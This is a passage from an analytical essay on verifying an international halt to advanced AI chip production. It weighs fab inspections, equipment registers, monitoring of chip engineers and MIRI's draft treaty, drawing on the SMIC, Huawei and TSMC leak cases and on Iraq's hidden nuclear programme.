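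Inspectors can look for hidden rooms and machines by checking the building against its declared design. Baker explains that states submit floor plans of nuclear facilities to the IAEA, which verifies them during and after construction using measuring tools, satellite images and sometimes equipment that detects altered or underground rooms. Chipmaking machines are large and depend on pipes, power and exhaust, so a production line should be difficult to hide from inspectors who can walk through the building with the plans. This check does not help if the violator uses a declared machine to make a prohibited chip.

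Monitoring what leaves the site is harder for chips than it was for missiles. Under their arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union set up permanent monitoring at three missile assembly plants, with 30 monitors living nearby. They fenced the perimeter and checked anything big enough to contain a banned missile, if necessary with an X-ray scanner. An H100 die is about three centimetres across and weighs a gram and a half. The dies for 100,000 chips would fit in the boot of a car, taking up little more than 60 litres and weighing under 150 kilograms. Monitors would have to check lorries, small parcels and perhaps staff. Gate checks would be better at catching chipmaking machines being removed or undeclared ones being brought in.

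### Following machines and materials

A register of EUV lithography machines would be the simplest part of the system to set up. ASML has shipped only a few hundred of these machines and services them, so it knows where they are. Inspectors could record the serial numbers and visit each machine. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would also require unanimous approval from its executive council for any transfer of chipmaking equipment.

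Immersion machines, which can also make AI chips, would take more work to monitor because there are well over a thousand of them and owners resell them. A register compiled from ASML's records would also omit the machines that China has begun to build for itself. To track those, inspectors would need access to Chinese toolmakers and to the firms that sell them lenses, lasers and stages.

Procurement audits compare what suppliers sold with what declared fabs say they bought. The Iran nuclear deal similarly required Iran to get approval for a wide range of nuclear-related purchases. For chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers tracking everything from raw materials to cleanroom parts. It rates this as only moderately feasible, because the materials may not be specific enough to AI, and estimates one to three years of preparation. Photoresist for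 EUV and spare parts for lithography machines would be good candidates for an audit, but auditing nitrogen and silane would flag too many innocent customers.

Customs and financial records can help inspectors find sellers they do not already watch. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites the American Blue Lantern programme, in which officials check arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. The paper also notes that making the goods domestically or buying them through shell companies could evade such records.

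None of these methods proves that a building contains a secret fab. To prove that, an inspecting body would need the right to carry out challenge inspections. A violator might clear a room of chips overnight, but an EUV machine is too large to remove that quickly. The 24 hours' notice that the IAEA gives for some of its inspections would leave little time to hide a fab. The host government could still refuse entry, or claim that the production line made only ordinary chips and demand that the inspectors prove otherwise.

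### What the proposals include

*How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026 by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only three include fab inspections, while six include some form of chip production tracking. Two include export controls on fab equipment, and by the paper's count neither of these also includes fab inspections. That slightly understates the overlap, because *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends both. The draft by Scher and colleagues is not counted among the three either, although it requires monitoring at fabs, which would presumably involve visits. Even so, most work in this field has focused on monitoring data centres and the chips inside them.

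The low number may matter little for now if Koopmanschap and Barten are right that covert fabs for frontier chips are infeasible today. They expect controls on fabs to weaken as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, and suggest tracking chipmaking equipment more closely when that happens. They do not consider this the most urgent gap, because they think a covert fab would still be larger and easier to detect than the data centre it was meant to supply, so the search for hidden data centres would fail first.

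That comparison is plausible for small violations but doubtful for large ones. A thousand H100s draw a little over a megawatt, less than even a minimal fab. A hundred thousand draw perhaps 13 to 26 times as much power as the small fab estimated above, yet that fab could make all of their processors in a year. Memory and packaging would add to the violator's footprint, unless it had stockpiled the memory. The paper does not test any method of detecting fabs, so its ranking rests on general reasoning about size and complexity.

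Koopmanschap and Barten also consider only technical feasibility. They leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which they say may take effect before the technical limits do, and they do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. The last omission matters for the idea of monitoring a few suppliers, because most of them are in the United States or allied countries. Those governments could monitor a Chinese buyer, but China would want the same assurance about a fab in Arizona and would be unlikely to accept a report from the American authorities as proof. Inspectors from both sides would therefore need access to the suppliers.

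### SMIC's 7-nanometre chip

American export controls on China are the closest thing to a real test of monitoring chip production through its equipment. The test is imperfect because China never agreed to the controls and they give no inspector the right to enter a fab. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, reached the 7-nanometre generation despite the controls.

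In December 2020 the United States put SMIC on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to sell to, to keep the company from making chips at 10 nanometres and below. But officials applied a presumption of denial only to licences for items "uniquely required" for such chips, and very little chipmaking equipment is. Industry sources told CSIS that fabs can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment when moving between the 14-nanometre generation and more advanced ones. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved 188 licences for sales to SMIC, worth nearly 42 billion dollars. EUV machines were the only equipment SMIC definitely could not buy, and it made chips in the restricted range without them.

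SMIC did not have to hide its fabs or most of its machines, but outsiders did not know how advanced a chip it could make with them. It was selling 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency-mining machines by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier. The Canadian firm TechInsights identified the process in 2022 by taking one of these chips apart. In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone with a more complex SMIC chip, and TechInsights confirmed the chip's origin within days. CSIS reports that the phone also contained memory from SK Hynix, which said it had stopped doing business with Huawei and was investigating.

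Taking products apart is reliable, but it comes late and works only on products that outsiders can obtain. TechInsights could buy products containing SMIC's chips because SMIC's customers were selling to the public. It would not be able to buy chips that a state put straight into a secret data centre.

SMIC has since developed a newer process, N+3, which TechInsights found in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor in December 2025. It is denser than the 7-nanometre process but falls short of the 5-nanometre chips made by TSMC and Samsung. Patel and colleagues had already reported in October 2024 that SMIC was running wafers on N+3. If they were right, outsiders waited more than a year for physical confirmation, even though SMIC is one of the most closely watched companies in the industry.

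### Huawei's network of fabs

Huawei's concealment was more deliberate. Cut off from foreign chipmakers in 2020, the company set out to build a Chinese supply chain through start-ups and acquisitions, with heavy state support. Patel and colleagues describe a network that covers materials, equipment, chip design, memory and advanced logic. Many of its firms were not on the Entity List, so they could import equipment that Huawei could not.

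Satellite images showed a start-up called Pengjin High-Tech building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a maker of advanced logic chips that was on the list. Pengjin said it would work with gallium nitride rather than the silicon used in AI chips. It could buy nearly any Western machine except EUV and a few other restricted tools. SMIC had two neighbouring fabs, one under restrictions and one free to import, joined by an enclosed bridge that carried wafers on an automated track. In other cases, a company could have a machine delivered to a warehouse and later move it to any fab it chose.

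Patel and colleagues combined the images with corporate records and equipment makers' accounts. They estimated that Huawei's network would spend 7.3 billion dollars on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, which would make it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. This is good evidence that outsiders can spot a large building programme, but weaker evidence about what happened inside the fabs, because the report infers from location and ownership that the firms shared equipment and does not show a restricted fab using a particular machine.

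Inspectors with access could have settled some of this easily. After checking the building plans, they would have treated the two linked SMIC fabs as one site, and a register of machines with follow-up visits would have shown whether a tool had moved across the street. For export controls, Patel and colleagues recommend the harsher approach of treating all Chinese fabs as interchangeable, because they assume that nobody can control how a buyer uses a machine once it is in the country.

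The most serious failure happened at TSMC, a declared and cooperative manufacturer. Huawei obtained wafers there through other Chinese firms, including the chip designer Sophgo, that placed the orders as their own. This became public in October 2024, after TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found a die made by TSMC. Patel and colleagues wrote of thousands of wafers, but American estimates in 2025 put the total at more than two million dies. That is 20 times the number in the worked example, though each was less powerful than an H100. Inspectors could not have detected the problem by counting wafers, because TSMC had recorded the orders properly. They would have had to examine the design, recognise it as an AI processor, and trace the finished dies to their real user.

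In December 2024 the United States added 140 more organisations to the Entity List, including the Huawei-linked chipmakers Pensun and SwaySure, and extended its export controls to more foreign-made equipment. Fab construction in China continued, and in May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of a group of new fabs in Shenzhen's Guanlan district and reported that Huawei was running one of them itself. If the immersion lithography machines that China now builds become good enough, tracking ASML's sales will reveal less and less about what the country can make.

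The two cases suggest that "fairly minimal monitoring" would not be enough, at least where other chip production continues. A few suppliers held most of the relevant information, since they knew which machines they had sold and to whom. But the authorities had also allowed sales to hundreds of legal factories and could not track the machines afterwards. Minimal monitoring is more plausible under a complete halt to advanced production, with both EUV and immersion machines scrapped or sealed. Any new order for a lithography mirror or a batch of EUV photoresist would then be suspicious, and a small group of auditors might well be enough to catch it.

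### How far things can stand in for people

Covert fabs take years to build, so even unreliable methods have many chances to find one. Suppose that a method has a probability p of detecting a project in any one year, and that k such methods work independently for t years. The probability that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(kt)

If each method has a 20 percent chance per year of detecting a violation, one method has a 67 percent chance of detecting a project that lasts five years, and three independent methods together have a 96 percent chance. If a declared fab switches to a prohibited design for only six months, the same three methods have a 28 percent chance of detecting it. Satellites and occasional audits therefore suit slow construction projects better, while working fabs need instruments and inspectors on site all the time.

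The 20 percent figure is only an illustration, and the assumption that the methods fail independently is optimistic. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* compares the combined methods to slices of Swiss cheese, with each slice covering holes in another. But a covert line inside a legal display factory would defeat satellite images, power records and gas purchases together, because the factory explains all three. Records of lithography parts would be more useful to add than a second kind of satellite, since the display factory would not explain the parts.

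On this evidence, monitoring fabs, machines and materials could provide most of the detection required against a new fab that needed foreign machines, and nearly all of it if the violator had to buy an EUV machine. It could also keep a reasonable check on output at declared fabs, though this would require intrusive access. It would be weakest against a state that already had a stock of immersion machines and could maintain them itself. There might then be no purchase to detect, and inspectors would have to find the building or rely on someone telling them about it.

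Equipment is also an uncertain guide to what a fab can make. CSIS concludes that in 2021 SMIC needed more experience with the machines it had, not necessarily more machines, to produce complex 7-nanometre chips. A complete register of its equipment might have looked much the same before and after its engineers learned to make those chips.

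## Monitoring people who know how to make chips

SMIC's engineers gained that experience by running wafers through the machines and working out what had gone wrong. Much of what they learned is tacit knowledge, skill that comes from practice and that documents do not fully convey. That gives some support to Krueger's suggestion that governments might need to monitor people who had worked in the industry. If a covert fab cannot run without experienced staff, the violator has to recruit them, and the people it approaches may refuse and report the offer.

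### Why designs are not enough

The idea is established in the study of nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the history of bomb programmes and designers' recollections to argue that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. A state that wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original work.

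The Soviet project had about as much help as documents could give. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, supplied a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb. Yuli Khariton's team set out to copy it with Stalin's full backing and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Much of the effort went into building an industry to produce plutonium. But MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, a book of essays that includes a version of the study, cites Khariton's view that his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. When Khariton asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number.

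Britain had experienced people as well as documents. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped to write a manual from memory. Copying the bomb took them five years. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The shaped explosive charges shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Planners had expected the whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme had more than 1,000 working on weapons alone.

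Chipmaking probably depends on practical skill even more than bomb-making does, because a fab has to repeat hundreds of steps on every wafer with hardly any errors. If each of n steps leaves a share s of the dies intact, the share that survives the whole process is:

Y = sⁿ

If 99.9 percent of dies survive each of 500 steps, 61 percent survive the whole process, and making 100,000 H100-class processors takes about 2,750 wafers. If only 99 percent survive each step, fewer than one die in a hundred survives the whole process, and the same order takes about 250,000 wafers. Real defects are less evenly distributed across the steps, but small differences in skill still matter a great deal.

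Skill also fades when nobody uses it. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, estimate that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced bomb designers, and that the number was falling as they retired. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the loss of tacit knowledge among the factors that would make disarmament hard to reverse. A complete halt to advanced chip production would have a similar effect over a few decades. The hardwired pause would not, because TSMC's engineers would stay in practice by making inference-only chips and keep training their successors.

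### Engineers who changed employers

The best-known person to carry know-how between chip companies is Liang Mong-song, who spent 17 years at TSMC and left in 2009. He later joined Samsung, which began mass production of 14-nanometre chips in early 2015, slightly ahead of TSMC's comparable process. Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, and two years later SMIC was producing 14-nanometre chips in volume.

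Liang wrote a resignation letter in December 2020 but did not act on it. In the letter, he claimed to have taken SMIC from 28 nanometres to 7 in about three years, which he thought would have taken other companies ten or more. He was in a dispute with the board and had good reason to exaggerate. SMIC also had foreign machines and state money, and Liang himself credited a team of more than 2,000 engineers. If his account is roughly right, one experienced leader can save a chipmaker years, provided that it already has a large technical staff.

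Inspectors might not have learned much by following Liang's career. Before Samsung formally hired him in 2011, he taught at a Korean university with close ties to the company. TSMC alleged that he was already passing on its secrets there, but if asked for his employer, he could have named the university.

China's EUV programme hid its recruits more carefully. The Reuters investigation of the Shenzhen prototype described former ASML engineers who had received large signing bonuses and worked under false names, with identity cards in those names. Some had already retired, so they had no employer who might notice their absence. People eventually talked to reporters, but by then the engineers had finished the prototype.

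### Whether documents and AI can replace experience

The nuclear record supports watching veterans less strongly than it first appears to. The Soviet team had no Los Alamos veterans but finished its copy of the bomb faster than the British team, which had many. The comparison is rough, because Stalin gave his project far more resources and British ministries were slow to release skilled staff. France and China also succeeded without extensive contact with anyone who had designed a working bomb. MacKenzie acknowledges that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked, while the first two by Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, failed badly. He accepts this as evidence against a strong version of the thesis.

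Later nuclear programmes raise the same doubt. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where states such as Iran found their workforce, if they were not recruiting unemployed Soviet weapons scientists. Plausibly, they trained their own people. A covert chip programme could do the same if it had capable engineers and enough time. The history therefore supports the more limited claim that a new programme with documents still needs a large staff and a long time to learn. Experienced recruits can shorten that time, so they are most valuable to a violator in a hurry.

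Stolen documents are still useful, especially to recipients who already have relevant expertise. In the TSMC case of 2025, described below, engineers photographed information about the company's newest process for use by a firm that makes chipmaking machines and already employed people who could understand the material. Pakistan had less expertise to build on when it developed nuclear weapons. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a proven bomb design, and Pakistan still took several years to master the implosion system.

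Simulation might replace some of the learning. American weapons laboratories have computer models of up to a million lines of code, yet the designers Mackenzie and Spinardi interviewed were emphatic that these did not remove the need for judgement. Some experimental evidence for chips comes from a contest that researchers at Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, reported in 2023. Engineers and algorithms competed to find the right settings for a simulated etching process at the lowest cost. Experienced engineers did better at the start, when they had little data, and the algorithms did better at the final tuning. Having engineers start the job and algorithms finish it cost half as much as leaving it all to engineers.

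The algorithms in that contest were far less capable than the AI models of 2026, so the result may understate what a violator could now automate. Most proposals for a halt would leave existing models in service, and a violator could use them to interpret measurements or suggest the next experiment. However, a model would need data from a working process, which chipmakers guard closely, and someone would still have to repair the machines. AI seems likely to reduce the number of experts a covert fab needs before it removes the need for them. As that number falls, monitoring would become less reliable, because the violator would have to approach fewer people.

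### How many people would be covered

Scher and colleagues suggest that roughly a million people work at the most relevant AI hardware companies. They reach this figure by adding up the staff of ten firms, with headcounts from 2023 to 2025. Over half of the total comes from Samsung and Huawei, many of whose employees make or sell phones and other electronics. The count also leaves out important suppliers such as Zeiss, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research. Narrower definitions give very different results:

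| Who is included | People |
|---|---|
| All staff of the ten firms counted by Scher and colleagues | 896,000 |
| The same firms without Samsung and Huawei | 425,000 |
| The same again without the chip designers Nvidia and AMD | 363,000 |
| TSMC and ASML only | 128,000 |
| TSMC's research and development staff | about 10,000 |
| "Crucial researchers", as Scher and colleagues estimate them | perhaps a few thousand |

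Excluding Samsung also excludes its tens of thousands of chipmaking staff, so the second and third figures are only rough. The smallest figure is a guess, and it may cover the wrong people. A violator trying to copy an existing process needs process-integration engineers, who make hundreds of separate steps work together, and technicians who can keep the machines running. It has little use for researchers working on the next generation of transistors.

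Who should be monitored also depends on what equipment remains after the halt. If states scrap both EUV and immersion machines, a violator has to build new ones, so the people to watch are those who know lithography optics and light sources, mostly at ASML, Zeiss and a few Chinese firms. If immersion machines stay in use, anyone who has run a 7-nanometre process on them is worth monitoring. SMIC, which has run such a process, had about 20,000 employees in 2023, though most of them presumably work on older chips.

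Former staff add to these numbers. If 5 percent of TSMC's 84,000 employees leave each year, about 42,000 leave over a decade. Many will have retired or gone into unrelated work, and their former employer may no longer have a current address for them. A register based on payrolls from the day the halt began would omit former staff, even though the Shenzhen project deliberately recruited retired engineers.

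A list of a few thousand named specialists would be manageable for an inspecting body, but it could easily leave out the people a covert fab needs. A list of several hundred thousand would include most of them, along with accountants, canteen managers and salespeople. An intermediate list based on job function, such as lithography, process integration and equipment maintenance, might include tens of thousands of people. Companies would have to help compile it, because job titles differ from firm to firm and give little idea of what someone can do.

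### What MIRI's draft treaty covers

Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, only two include monitoring of researchers' employment, and both come from MIRI. Five include whistleblower protection, and four include interviews or other human intelligence. Article IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues sets out what employment monitoring would involve for AI researchers.

Each state would make a domestic agency responsible for staying in contact with researchers in areas close to the prohibited ones and for punishing violations. A research division within the treaty's technical body would then develop international checks. These could include interviewing people who have worked on restricted research or now work in adjacent areas, and monitoring their employment status. American and Chinese auditors could also work inside selected high-risk organisations. The division would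 report to the executive council, keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible.

The draft exists in two versions. The paper mentions only employment status, while *Article IX* on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies adds researchers' "whereabouts". A yearly form would be enough to track employment, but the article does not define "whereabouts", which could mean anything from a home address to continuous location data.

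Other articles determine whether Article IX covers chip workers. Article VI directs monitoring at chip production facilities and key inputs, and does not mention employees. The research restricted under Article VIII includes advances in fabricating AI-relevant chips and designing more efficient ones. An engineer who developed a new TSMC process before the treaty would therefore seem to have worked on a restricted topic and so to fall under Article IX.

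That reading is an inference from the two articles, and the drafters' notes suggest otherwise. Scher and colleagues write that monitoring "could be extended" to semiconductor researchers and engineers if states accept the extra cost, which implies that they did not think the draft already covered these people. Even the broader reading would leave out technicians who maintain an existing production line. They are not advancing fabrication, so Article IX would not apply to them, although a covert fab would need such people.

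Scher and colleagues suggest watching chip companies as a cheaper alternative to watching individuals. They argue that a small group of rogue engineers would struggle to build a fab, because the industry depends on so many specialised suppliers. This is persuasive for their own plan, under which the companies keep operating. Under a complete halt, many of the companies would close or dismiss their advanced-process staff, so watching companies would no longer cover those people. Watching individuals instead would mean monitoring about 200 times as many people as in AI, since Scher and colleagues estimate that there are a million hardware employees and around 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies.

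### Measures from mild to intrusive

Rewarding and protecting whistleblowers doesn't require a list of people. Article X of the draft would let anyone with credible information, including suppliers and contractors, report a violation. It would make non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against such reports and offer asylum to informants and their families. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that international regulations with whistleblower programmes "may be sufficient" to detect a covert chip supply chain, and rates this as highly feasible within a year.

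Whether that optimism is justified depends mainly on how many people the project has to approach and how willing they are to talk. The calculation is the same as for independent detection methods. If a recruiter approaches 300 people and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 95 percent. At 0.1 percent per person, it is 26 percent. A foreign firm trying to hire strangers from TSMC probably faces the higher rate. A government that quietly reassigns its own engineers may face a much lower one, because those engineers may be loyal, afraid or unaware of the project's purpose. Their reports would also be less independent of one another. Generous rewards and a safe way out for relatives would help most with these engineers.

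Paid redeployment leaves fewer people with a reason to accept an offer of covert chip work. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes funded placements for former AI developers, partly because this would make it more expensive for rogue states to hire them. The precedent for Article IX is the centre that kept Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work after 1991. Paying 5,000 chip specialists $200,000 each would cost $1 billion a year. Covering 425,000 people at the same rate would cost $85 billion a year, so the programme would have to be selective or rely on ordinary employers for most of the jobs.

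A voluntary register could run alongside the payments, with engineers giving their skills and current employer in return for help finding work. Honest people would have a reason to sign up, but so would anyone who wanted to look honest, and people who had already agreed to join a covert project could stay away. If reporting new employers were compulsory, they could not legally stay away, but they could still hide the project behind a false company name or an academic post, like Liang's, unless someone checked what work they were doing.

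Interviews can provide that check. An interviewer who knows the field might notice that an engineer can't account for the past two years, or that several former colleagues have gone to the same obscure firm. If each interviewer saw one person per working day, or about 200 a year, 25 interviewers could see 5,000 people annually. Seeing all 896,000 each year would take nearly 4,500 interviewers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also includes employee interviews in its fab inspections, which would be a natural place to start while some plants remain open.

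Scher and colleagues would let the researcher's home state oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. This protects the interviewee from a foreign interrogator, but it also lets a government that is breaking the agreement have officials present, a problem weapons inspectors had in Iraq. Interviewees would answer more candidly without officials there, though a frightened engineer might not believe the interview was private.

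Notice of foreign travel is more intrusive because it covers holidays and family visits as well as work. The MIRI team recommends discouraging AI researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states, and says the US government already does this for staff at important research offices. Applied to chip engineers, travel notice would be useful against a state that has to recruit abroad, but not against one that staffs a project at home with its own citizens.

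Tracking specialists' locations could reveal a domestic project if it showed dozens of lithography specialists travelling to the same warehouse every day. But the authorities would have to collect location data on many people who had done nothing suspicious, and a careful violator would tell its staff to leave their phones at home. Keeping specialists' current addresses on record and visiting them occasionally would provide some of the same information while collecting much less data.

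Neither version of Article IX mentions intercepting communications. But the paper allows states to verify compliance with "national technical means", which it defines to include cyber and signals capabilities. Article X requires states to use these means in line with international law but sets no separate rule on whose calls or messages states may collect. A division of the technical body would be ready to receive what states learn. Intelligence agencies' wiretaps could therefore become part of the verification system, even though Scher and colleagues say their checks on researchers aim to be non-invasive.

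Who does the monitoring can matter as much as how it is done. Article IX relies on a domestic agency for routine contact with researchers, which makes sense when the threat is a private firm or a foreign recruiter. But if the government is running the covert fab, that agency would know which engineers had disappeared and would have no reason to report it. Other states would then need their own access to researchers and engineers, or sources that the government did not control.

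### Taiwan's law and the TSMC case

Existing rules on chip workers offer some evidence of what monitoring people can achieve, although governments wrote them to protect national industries. Taiwan's National Security Act, as amended in 2022, protects a list of core technologies that includes chip processes more advanced than 14 nanometres, according to The Decoder's *US considers tracking AI chips, TSMC fires employees over the theft*. The act punishes people who steal these technologies or use them abroad without permission, but does not require every engineer to register.

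The first case against a company under these provisions involved TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Chen Li-ming had worked on yield at a TSMC fab before joining the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), prosecutors said he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information between late 2023 and mid-2025. The colleagues photographed material on etching equipment, and Tokyo Electron could use this information to improve its machines and win more of TSMC's business.

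In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other TSMC engineers to between two and six years. It also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about US$5 million), but may suspend the fine if the company pays compensation. Prosecutors had argued that the subsidiary failed to supervise Chen properly. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reported that Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected appeals by two of the engineers in July.

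TSMC found the leak itself, after routine monitoring showed unusual access to its files. This is encouraging for targeted monitoring, because the company caught the leak by watching its own confidential data, without having to follow employees around. But according to prosecutors, Chen had been asking for information for well over a year before TSMC alerted the authorities. File logs also don't record what a former engineer remembers. After a complete halt, there might be no company to keep the logs unless the inspecting body took over the archives.

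Taiwan also restricts some people directly. Employees of organisations that work on core technologies with substantial government funding need permission to travel to China, and the requirement can continue for three years after they leave the job. In 2021 the labour ministry told recruitment sites to remove advertisements for jobs in China. Recruiters adapted by working through front companies. In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators, who were looking into 11 Chinese companies, accused SMIC of using a firm registered in Samoa to set up an office in Taiwan and hire engineers. The authorities found the recruiters partly by examining businesses, which is less intrusive than watching every engineer the recruiters might approach.

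### South Korea's designated engineers

South Korea comes closer to a list of named individuals. Under a law on strategic industries that took effect in 2022, companies can designate specialists who work on protected technologies and sign contracts with them that restrict moves to foreign competitors. A company that fears a leak can ask the government for information on a designated specialist's travel into and out of the country. In late 2021, the government also announced plans for a database to monitor the travel of engineers in key industries.

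These powers are an approximate precedent for a targeted register with travel records. They are narrower than Article IX in one respect, because a company has to identify the person and the technology first. They also leave much of the initiative to employers, who may designate too many people to stop them from joining a rival.

In December 2025, in one of several Korean cases over memory chips, prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung staff, with passing technology for advanced memory to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. They said one researcher had copied out details of hundreds of process steps by hand, which would have left no trace in an electronic log. They also said CXMT used the information and became the first Chinese company to mass-produce memory of that class. Some of the alleged leaks dated from 2016, so the case is poor evidence on whether the 2022 law deters anyone.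 But it suggests that authorities can take most of a decade to uncover a transfer of know-how, even when a wealthy company is eager to help them.

### American limits on working for Chinese fabs

Since October 2022 the United States has required its citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supporting the production of certain advanced chips at fabs in China. The rule covers advanced memory and logic chips of 14 or 16 nanometres and below, and it applies wherever the person lives. Servicing a machine can count as support. The government can apply the rule without tracking anyone's movements because most of the people affected work for companies that have strong reasons to obey it.

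Within days of the rule's publication, American equipment makers withdrew staff from some Chinese fabs, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. At least 43 senior executives at listed Chinese chip companies were American citizens at the time, and had to consider whether their work was still legal. In 2023 the US government exempted people employed by companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, which narrowed the rule to the cases that concerned the government most.

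The longer-term results were weaker. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, gave up his American citizenship and kept running the company. SMIC continued to make 7-nanometre chips and developed its denser N+3 process. The American rule did not apply to Liang, perhaps SMIC's most valuable recruit, because he is from Taiwan. He had also arrived five years before the rule took effect, which gave him time to train SMIC's own engineers, and a restriction on foreigners could not remove them.

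Under a production halt, states could agree to apply such restrictions to everyone with the relevant skills, whatever their nationality. That would close the gap Liang passed through. Enforcement would still be harder than it is for Taiwan or South Korea, whose governments want to keep the knowledge at home and can count on companies to report a theft. A government that secretly resumed production would protect the engineers involved, and its chip companies might help it.

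## What past weapons inspections found and missed

Governments have hidden weapons programmes and protected the people who ran them. None of those programmes made chips, but they are the best available evidence on whether inspectors can find work a state wants to hide, and whether inspectors must watch a whole population to find it.

The known cases exclude any programme that nobody found. Baker doubts that many nuclear programmes are missing, because states usually want rivals to know they have the bomb, and a change of leadership can expose old secrets. According to SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, South Africa built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and admitted it only in 1993. A state with secret AI chips would have less reason to announce them, since it would want to keep using them.

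### Iraq's enrichment programme

After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, to the level needed for a bomb. Davis and Kay, who served on the teams that uncovered the effort, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers over the following decade and cost 5 to 10 billion dollars.

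Much of the early work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre where IAEA inspectors were already checking two reactors. The IAEA's agreement with Iraq covered declared nuclear material, so inspectors had no routine access to the other buildings. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and no government had given it a reason to request one in Iraq.

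Iraq also chose a method nobody was looking for, electromagnetic separation, which uses powerful magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions. The lighter isotope curves more sharply, so operators can collect it separately. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and then dropped it as inefficient. Iraqi engineers started from unclassified American data and added modern computer controls. Export controls did not cover the materials and electronics they needed. To avoid suspicion, they ordered the iron magnet cores from Europe as rough castings and machined them in Iraq.

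The programme came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In early 1991, an American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at a large building at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, and bombers destroyed the site. Under the ceasefire, Iraq had to accept inspectors with the right to go anywhere. During their first visit, an electrical engineer fled the country and described a huge electromagnetic project. Observers also saw Iraqis repeatedly burying, digging up and moving large metal discs.

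Inspectors needed surprise to find the equipment. They had given at least six hours' notice of their earlier attempts, and Iraqi officials had frustrated every one. On 28 June 1991 a team arrived unannounced at a military compound at Al Fallujah. Guards refused to let it in but allowed some members to climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 lorries leaving by the back. Colleagues drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them. In September a team of 45 found bomb-design reports and the programme's staff and purchasing records in Baghdad. Some of the documents were across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months. Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days before agreeing to let it copy the documents.

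By mid-1992, inspectors had carried out 12 nuclear inspections in Iraq, in teams of 25 to 45 people who worked for about two weeks at a time. That adds up to at most about 20 person-years of fieldwork. They concentrated on buildings, lorries, files and senior staff, and did not need to monitor the country's roughly 18 million people. But they relied on leads from intelligence agencies, and their powers came from Iraq's military defeat. China and the United States would not accept inspections on those terms.

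Iraq's nuclear programme suggests that a large staff does not make leaks inevitable. If the programme had averaged 10,000 people over ten years, and one in 10,000 had reported it each year, outsiders would have received about ten reports. Yet the IAEA recalled in 1992 that there had been only press speculation, and that national sources held what little further information existed. Intelligence agencies may have had informants they never acknowledged. Most of the workers probably also did not know what they were building, and those who did had good reason to fear for their families.

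### What interviews added

Inspectors used the captured staff records to decide whom to question. Once Iraq admitted to enrichment, its physicists gave seminars and long interviews, which convinced Davis and Kay that the Iraqis had solved the relevant problems at the prototype stage. Officials still withheld much. In August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq promptly invited the IAEA to Baghdad to receive information that it said he had ordered officials to withhold. The information covered a crash programme begun after the invasion of Kuwait. Four years of exceptionally intrusive inspections had not uncovered the full story. The Federation of American Scientists also describes a cache of documents at a farm that revealed the role of Iraq's intelligence service.

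The inspectors nevertheless achieved their main aim. The IAEA reported, in conclusions reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that it had removed all of Iraq's weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminated the country's practical capacity to make more.

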